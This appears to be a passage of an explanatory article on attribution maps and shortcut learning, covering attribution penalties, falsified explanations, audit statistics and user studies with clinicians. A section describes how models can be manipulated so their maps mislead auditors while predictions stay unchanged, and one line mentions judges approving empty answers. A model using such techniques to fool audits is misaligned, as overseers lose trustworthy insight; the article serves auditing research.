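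Even the 1.6-point gain in accuracy may be slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues tried five strengths for each kind of guidance and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the images with random cues. Picking the best of five tends to produce a small gain even if the guidance does nothing. The 14 points are more striking because the researchers didn't select the models based on their maps.

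Keep-only tests gave similar results. For each model, the researchers subtracted its accuracy on images showing only the cue from its accuracy on images showing only the object. Object-only training increased this difference most reliably, especially for corner squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. The attribution penalties had smaller and less consistent effects.

The improvement in the maps also depended on the attribution method. It was clear for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. We would expect this if training had partly adjusted the gradients rather than the model's reliance on the cue, as in the example of the tag.

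Finally, the researchers checked whether the new maps were faithful. They removed pixels in steps, once starting with those that scored highest and once with those that scored lowest, and calculated

score = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³,

where n is the number of steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the model still gives its original answer after i steps of removing the highest-scoring pixels, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the same for the lowest-scoring pixels. A faithful map has a high score, because removing the pixels it highlights changes the answer early.

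In one case, ResNet18 was trained on images in which the corner square matched the label 95% of the time. Combining all four kinds of guidance improved its accuracy with random cues, reduced its reliance on the square and shifted its maps towards the clothing, but the maps became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps shifted further towards the clothing than the model's reliance did. The original maps looked worse but correctly highlighted the square.

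They compare the problem to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise it. Their experiment used artificial images and only one attribution method for guidance, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026), for example, supervising explanations greatly improved most networks on a task with planted shortcuts, where they had performed near chance without it.

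Instead of penalising attribution, developers can also use it to create new training data. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) finds image regions whose removal pushes the model towards a wrong class, fills them with other content and trains on the altered images. The paper reports better accuracy and generalisation. Like object-only training, this method changes the evidence available to the model.

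### Why a colour cast escapes both the map and the remedy

A corner square lies outside the clothing, so attribution on it looks wrong, and an object-only copy of the image removes the square. A colour cast also covers the clothing, so a model can read the colour from the clothing's own pixels. If it does, its attribution map will highlight the clothing.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 20 of which belong to the object, and a colour cast adds c to every pixel. A linear model computes Σ wᵢxᵢ, so the cast changes its output by c × Σ wᵢ. This table compares a model that uses all the pixels with one that uses only the object's:

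| | Uses every pixel | Uses only the object |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each pixel in use | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| Object's share of the gradient | 20% | 100% |
| Change in output if c = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An attribution penalty could turn the first model into the second. The map would then look perfect, but the model would depend on the colour cast as much as before.

Training on object-only copies has the same weakness, because the object keeps its tint, which still predicts the label. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiment, this training helped less, and less consistently, with colour casts than with corner squares. Varying the tint at random during training would work better, as would removing colour altogether if the task doesn't need it. An auditor can also change the tint of a test image without changing the object's shape.

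A related problem arises in methods that don't use maps when a shortcut and genuine evidence nearly always occur together. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) analysed penalties on the weights a model gives its extracted features. If a shortcut and a genuine feature are perfectly correlated, a penalty that favours using few features may lead the model to keep the shortcut and drop the genuine feature, while a penalty on squared weights shrinks the weights of both.

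### Chest X-rays with better maps and no better diagnoses

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tried to improve X-ray models by guiding their attribution. They expected that models with better maps would also generalise better.

In one task, models had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospital collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in testing, 90% came from the other. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the misleading cue was whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. This correlation was also reversed in testing.

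The approved region was a central circle for the heart task and radiologists' boxes for pneumonia. To score a map, the researchers took as many of its highest-scoring pixels as there were pixels in the region, then divided the overlap between the two areas by their combined area. The table gives the average scores of gradient maps over ten training runs.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: map overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: map overlap |
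|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the region shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, data without the misleading correlation | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

GradMask penalises gradients outside the region. ActDiff instead shuffles the pixels outside the region in a copy of each image and trains the model to form similar internal representations of the copy and the original.

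On the heart task, GradMask and ActDiff improved both the maps and the diagnoses. Shuffling the outside pixels gave the best diagnoses but did not improve the maps. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while its maps' overlap with the radiologists' boxes fell slightly. GradMask's maps overlapped with the boxes as much as those of models trained without the misleading correlation, but its diagnoses were no better than guessing, which an auditor could not have told from the overlap alone.

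However, the pneumonia maps were poor throughout. If the boxes cover a tenth of the image, random maps would have an overlap of about 0.05, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Viviano and colleagues also caution that they used small medical datasets with large shifts between training and testing. In a simpler task with artificial images, where the cue always lay outside the approved region, models with better maps also generalised better.

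They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be in one particular part of the image. The direction of the beam changes how the lungs, shoulders and torso look, so a model can use it without looking outside the lungs. The colour cast poses the same difficulty.

### Penalising attribution in a whole neighbourhood

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the attribution penalty but make it harder to satisfy without changing the model. They penalise the largest gradient anywhere in a neighbourhood of each training input:

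loss = prediction error + λ × max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ of size at most ε.

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant inputs and 0 for relevant ones, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In the tag example, the slope is zero at s = 0 and s = 1 but reaches 1.5 at s = 0.5. A neighbourhood that extends halfway from an untagged image to a tagged one would therefore expose the dependence.

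Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. One samples random changes, another searches for the worst change, and the third, certified approximation calculates a limit that no change in the neighbourhood can exceed. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group of test inputs. The "earlier combination" combines a certified form of Heo and colleagues' training on changed inputs with the gradient penalty.

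| Data | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Earlier combination | Random | Search | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with grey squares | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Skin images with coloured squares | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Film reviews with planted names | 0.1% | 64.7% | not tested | 74.0% | 83.0% | not tested |
| Skin lesions, some with coloured patches | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
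| Plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The certified version did better than the earlier combination on all four image datasets, though the difference on skin lesions was well within the variation between training runs. The other two versions were less consistent. The researchers did not report certified results for their largest models, ResNet-18 and BERT.

Unlike an ordinary map, the certified version also bounds how much changing the pixels marked irrelevant can change the model's output. If the gradient for those pixels can't exceed δ anywhere in the neighbourhood, changing them by a distance r within it can change the output by at most δ × r. With a limit of 0.01 and a change of size 2, for example, the output moves by at most 0.02. This bound covers only the marked pixels and only changes within the neighbourhood, so it would not rule out reliance on a colour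 cast that also covers the object.

The method still depends on people marking the right region. When Ghitu and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the masks, oversized masks did the most damage because the penalty also suppressed genuine evidence, while undersized masks had little effect. The researchers also warn that a model with several shortcuts may rely more on the others when training suppresses one of them.

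### Maps falsified on purpose

Guidance can produce misleading maps by accident, but several research groups have shown that people can also produce them deliberately. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) altered image classifiers so that their maps highlighted irrelevant places across the whole validation set, while accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Altering a model to mislead one attribution method often misled others too, so agreement between methods is only limited evidence that a map is accurate.

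In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that, under a common assumption about the structure of real data, any classifier has a counterpart that gives the same answers on that data but produces almost any chosen gradient map. Ordinary accuracy tests can't distinguish the two. They also proposed a modified map that reflects only the ways real inputs vary, and found it much harder to manipulate.

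The problem extends beyond gradients and older models. Sarpong and Commey describe published work in which a discriminatory model appeared harmless under LIME and SHAP. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that targeted manipulation can change the maps for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without changing the model's predictions.

These demonstrations show what is possible but don't measure how often it happens. They matter most when the developer supplies the map and has a reason to want a favourable result, as when a bank defends its loan decisions to a regulator.

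### What a low share is worth after such training

A low share of attribution on hospital markers is evidence against a shortcut only if it is more common in models without one. Suppose that 80% of sound models and 20% of models with a shortcut have a low share. If half of all models have the shortcut, a model with a low share has an 80% chance of being sound. Now suppose the developers penalise attribution on the markers, and 95% of sound models and 90% of those with a shortcut end up with a low share. The chance that a model with a low share is sound is then 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51%, barely above the 50% chance before anyone looked at the map.

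The auditor should therefore ask whether attribution was used in training and, if so, which method and region the developers used. Choosing between finished models by their maps raises the same concern, because it also favours models whose maps look right. A high share of attribution on the markers is still a warning after such training, because it means the penalty failed even to keep attribution off them.

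If the developers have a version of the model from before the penalty, its maps may still show which cues to suspect. The auditor can then randomise those cues in the test data and measure the guided model's accuracy, as Dembinsky and colleagues did. Swapping the hospital markers between X-rays is a fair test of a guided model because it measures the effect on the diagnosis, which the penalty on the map did not directly control.

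## How often people overlook the warning

Nobody has a reliable overall rate for how often people overlook the warning. A suspicious attribution map helps only if someone computes it, the display includes the suspicious part, and the reader notices the problem and acts on it. A review of 25 papers on COVID-19 imaging found that only three had validated their explanations. In user studies, people often accepted faulty models even when a map showed the fault.

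### Maps that nobody computes

Developers can train, test and release a model without computing any attribution. A collapsed training run drew researchers' attention to the judges that approved empty answers. The COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues studied drew attention by failing at other hospitals.

According to Antony, Kakileti and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, most proposals for detecting COVID-19 from X-rays either don't analyse the model's explanations or show maps for only a few images. They don't give a count. Instead, they computed Grad-CAM maps for several networks on 6,562 X-rays, and for each map calculated

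lung fraction = (highlighted pixels inside the lungs) / (all highlighted pixels).

On average across the networks, the lung fraction was below 40% for 66% of the images. That share rose to 70% after the researchers sent the images through WhatsApp, which compresses pictures.

This doesn't mean the networks relied on shortcuts for 66% of the images. Unlike an enrichment ratio, the lung fraction doesn't account for the lungs' size. If the lungs fill 35% of an X-ray, a map that spreads attribution evenly has a lung fraction of 35% and counts as suspicious. There was also no sound model for comparison. Still, a figure like this would have given the networks' developers a good reason to investigate.

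People can easily miss a shortcut if they look at only a few attribution maps. Hinns and Martens point out that the maps may not reveal a shortcut in every image, even if the model uses it consistently. Suppose the shortcut is visible in 10% of a model's maps. A developer who looks at five random maps has a 59% chance of missing it, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. With 30 maps, the chance falls to 4%.

### Tokens missing from the display

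In language models, a display may leave out the tokens that an auditor of uninformative inputs needs to see. There is a legitimate reason to leave them out. If an attention sink scores 20 and the highest-scoring word scores 2, a colour scale from 0 to 20 makes every word look pale. Removing the sink makes the differences between words visible. Tan, Zhang and colleagues left out special tokens for this reason when they scaled their maps.

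If the software drops a separator and rescales the remaining scores, the remaining tokens appear to account for the whole prediction. Suppose the separator has a score of 6 and the words have a total of 4. The separator's share is 60%, but the display shows 100% for the words. It would look the same if the separator's score had been zero.

With integrated gradients, an auditor can use completeness to detect hidden tokens. If the output is 5 higher than at the baseline and the visible signed scores add up to 2, the hidden tokens must account for the missing 3, apart from any approximation error. However, hidden scores of +3 and −3 would cancel, so the auditor should also compare the number of tokens displayed with the number the model received. A better display would base the colour scale on the words but print the special tokens' share next to the map.

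An incomplete explanation can also make people less suspicious. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

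All participants saw eight candidates' profiles and the model's predictions. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of each candidate's characteristics and profiles of similar candidates. This extra information was correct, but the researchers deliberately left out the feature importance scores that would have exposed the model.

People who saw the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two groups. Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing. The study didn't use attribution maps, so it applies to hidden tokens only by analogy. Still, it suggests that a detailed display with the crucial part missing can be worse than a sparse one.

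### Readers who don't reject the model

The most direct test of whether people recognise a shortcut from a map is the user study that Adebayo and colleagues ran alongside their computed measures. They asked 200 people to assess models that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave their reasons.

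The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups and told only one of them about possible shortcuts. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad attribution maps.
- Scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.
- The training images that had most influenced the prediction.

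The table gives the median ratings. The faulty model relied on a planted shortcut, and "notice" means the researchers had told participants about possible shortcuts.

| Explanation | Sound model, no notice | Sound model, notice | Faulty model, no notice | Faulty model, notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
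| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV led participants to clearly reject the faulty model, and only when they were told about possible shortcuts. The median for SmoothGrad was 3 in both groups, so the notice didn't make its maps more effective by this measure. TCAV may have worked better because it gives a separate score for each named concept. Someone who suspects a particular cue can look up its score, whereas a SmoothGrad user has to find the cue in a noisy picture.

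The maps may have made people a little more cautious, since the faulty model's median rating was 4 with predictions alone. But people with notice who saw only predictions rated the faulty model above the sound one, so a one-point difference may not mean much. The medians also don't show how many people overlooked the warning. The median could be 3 if almost half the group chose 1 or 2, or if nobody did.

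### Clinicians with biased models

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger experiment, which tested clinicians on the kind of decision they make at work. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half of the clinicians saw heatmaps with the model's predictions.

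Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmap |
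|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With heatmaps, clinicians regained only about two of the 11 points they had lost with the biased models, and this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat but almost certainly didn't make up the full loss.

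In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the biased models' heatmaps lay entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. Her team thought this was obvious and expected clinicians to notice. The result is discouraging because these heatmaps were easier to interpret than most real ones. However, the clinicians' accuracy alone can't show whether they missed the problem or noticed it and trusted the prediction anyway.

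### When explanations help and when they mislead

Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps added. The last increase was not statistically significant, and because the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, it might have come from looking at the scans again. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for trust and understandability, but such ratings don't show whether people can use a map to find a fault.

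*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants saw maps that marked visually conspicuous parts of the image, regardless of what the classifier used. These participants were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people who saw no explanation. Some attribution methods could mislead people in the same way, because they also highlight conspicuous shapes that the model ignores.

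*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five explanation displays, including LIME and SHAP, on people without machine learning expertise. The better people understood a display of a biased model, the more bias they perceived and the less they trusted the model. So people can respond sensibly to a warning they understand. But the researchers could also increase trust by redesigning the display to make the bias less apparent, without making the model fairer.

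### Heatmaps in COVID-19 papers

User studies put readers in an artificial situation. To see what researchers do with their own maps, Hryniewska, Bombiński and colleagues (2020), in *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images*, reviewed 25 papers on detecting or assessing COVID-19 from X-rays and CT scans, selecting only papers that included explanations. Twelve of the 25 used Grad-CAM.

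Most of the papers printed coloured images without assessing whether the explanations were valid. Seven had consulted radiologists about their models, and three had validated their explanations. The reviewers, who included radiologists, then looked at the published maps. One map centred on the collarbones, shoulder blades and soft tissue outside the lungs. Another missed the signs of disease that a radiologist had marked with arrows, and a third highlighted the whole image.

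The attribution map that highlighted the collarbones and shoulder blades warranted a follow-up test, like the one in which DeGrave and colleagues moved a patient's shoulders in an X-ray image. Hospitals often X-ray severely ill patients lying down, with the beam passing from front to back, so a model could learn to recognise the patient's position instead of the disease.

For the 12 papers that had appeared in journals, Hryniewska and colleagues also recorded whether the maps accurately marked signs of disease. They judged that the maps did in two papers, probably did in four and did not in four, and the question didn't apply to the other two. Only two of the 12 had tested their model on a different database.

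These figures don't show how many of the papers overlooked a shortcut. A paper that prints a heatmap without comment may have a sound model, and a poor heatmap may come from the explanation method rather than the model. Hryniewska and colleagues want explanations to match radiologists' markings to the pixel, which a coarse method like Grad-CAM can't do. They also had few published images to judge. The papers aren't independent, either. Fifteen of the 25 used the same public collection of X-rays, so many of the models could have learned the same shortcuts.

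### Explaining a warning away

A reader who notices a strange attribution map may still find a reason to dismiss it. For example, a clinician who sees a heatmap highlight thin bones might reason that thin bones indicate old age and that old people often get pneumonia. That is true, but it doesn't help determine whether this patient has pneumonia or heart failure.

We have little direct evidence of how often people overlook the warning, because researchers seldom report what they thought of a bad map. Hryniewska and colleagues object to one paper that accepted maps because they "roughly indicate the infection location". This may have been a reasonable allowance for a coarse method or an excuse for a faulty model, and we can't tell which from the wording alone.

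Good results can also make a warning easier to dismiss. In another paper in the review, models pre-trained on ordinary photographs performed better than models without this training but relied on irrelevant markers in the X-rays. The paper's author reported the problem, but a developer who only wanted the higher score would have had a motive to ignore it.

Odd attribution maps sometimes have a harmless explanation, since attention sinks, suppressors and stored summaries all produce them in models that work properly. But an auditor can test these explanations, and someone who offers one without testing it has dismissed the warning too early.

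### A team that acted on the warning

In *COVIDNet-CT*, Gunraj, Wang and Wong (2020) describe a network for detecting COVID-19 in CT scans. In early experiments, they used an explanation method called GSInquire to find the parts of each scan that most influenced the network. It showed that the network was using imaging artefacts and the table the patient lay on.

They responded by removing everything outside the patient's body from the training images. Unlike an attribution penalty, this took the table out of those images, so the network could no longer use it as a cue there.

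The final network classified 99.1% of the test images correctly. But these images came from the same collection as the training images, so a cue inside the body, such as a difference in brightness between hospitals, could have remained unnoticed.

A second explanation method may also give a different result from the first. Wang and Wong had previously helped to develop COVID-Net, a network for X-rays, and had audited it with GSInquire too. When Antony and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to versions of COVID-Net, as many as 70% of the images had a lung fraction below 40%. This could be a shortcut that the first audit missed or a false alarm from Grad-CAM. Changing the areas outside the lungs and measuring the effect on the diagnosis would help to decide which it is.

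### Why there is no overall rate

To calculate how often people overlook the warning, researchers would need to follow a group of models with known shortcuts from training to release and record what happened at each step. None of these studies does that. Researchers also can't simply combine the results, because the studies involve different models, readers and tasks.

How often the warning leads to action depends on every step, from computing the maps to responding to them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50% of teams compute enough maps, 90% of those teams use a display that includes the cue, 40% of their readers notice it and 80% of those readers act. The warning then leads to action in 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 14%, of cases. Doubling the proportion of readers who notice the cue would raise this only to 29%, because half the teams would still not have enough maps.

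The review by Hryniewska and colleagues gives a rough picture of one field in the first months of a pandemic, when researchers were working quickly with poor data. It excluded COVID-19 papers that had no explanations, so we can't use it to estimate how many there were. We also can't use it to estimate how often language model developers compute attribution on special tokens, or to learn what they do when the result looks suspicious.
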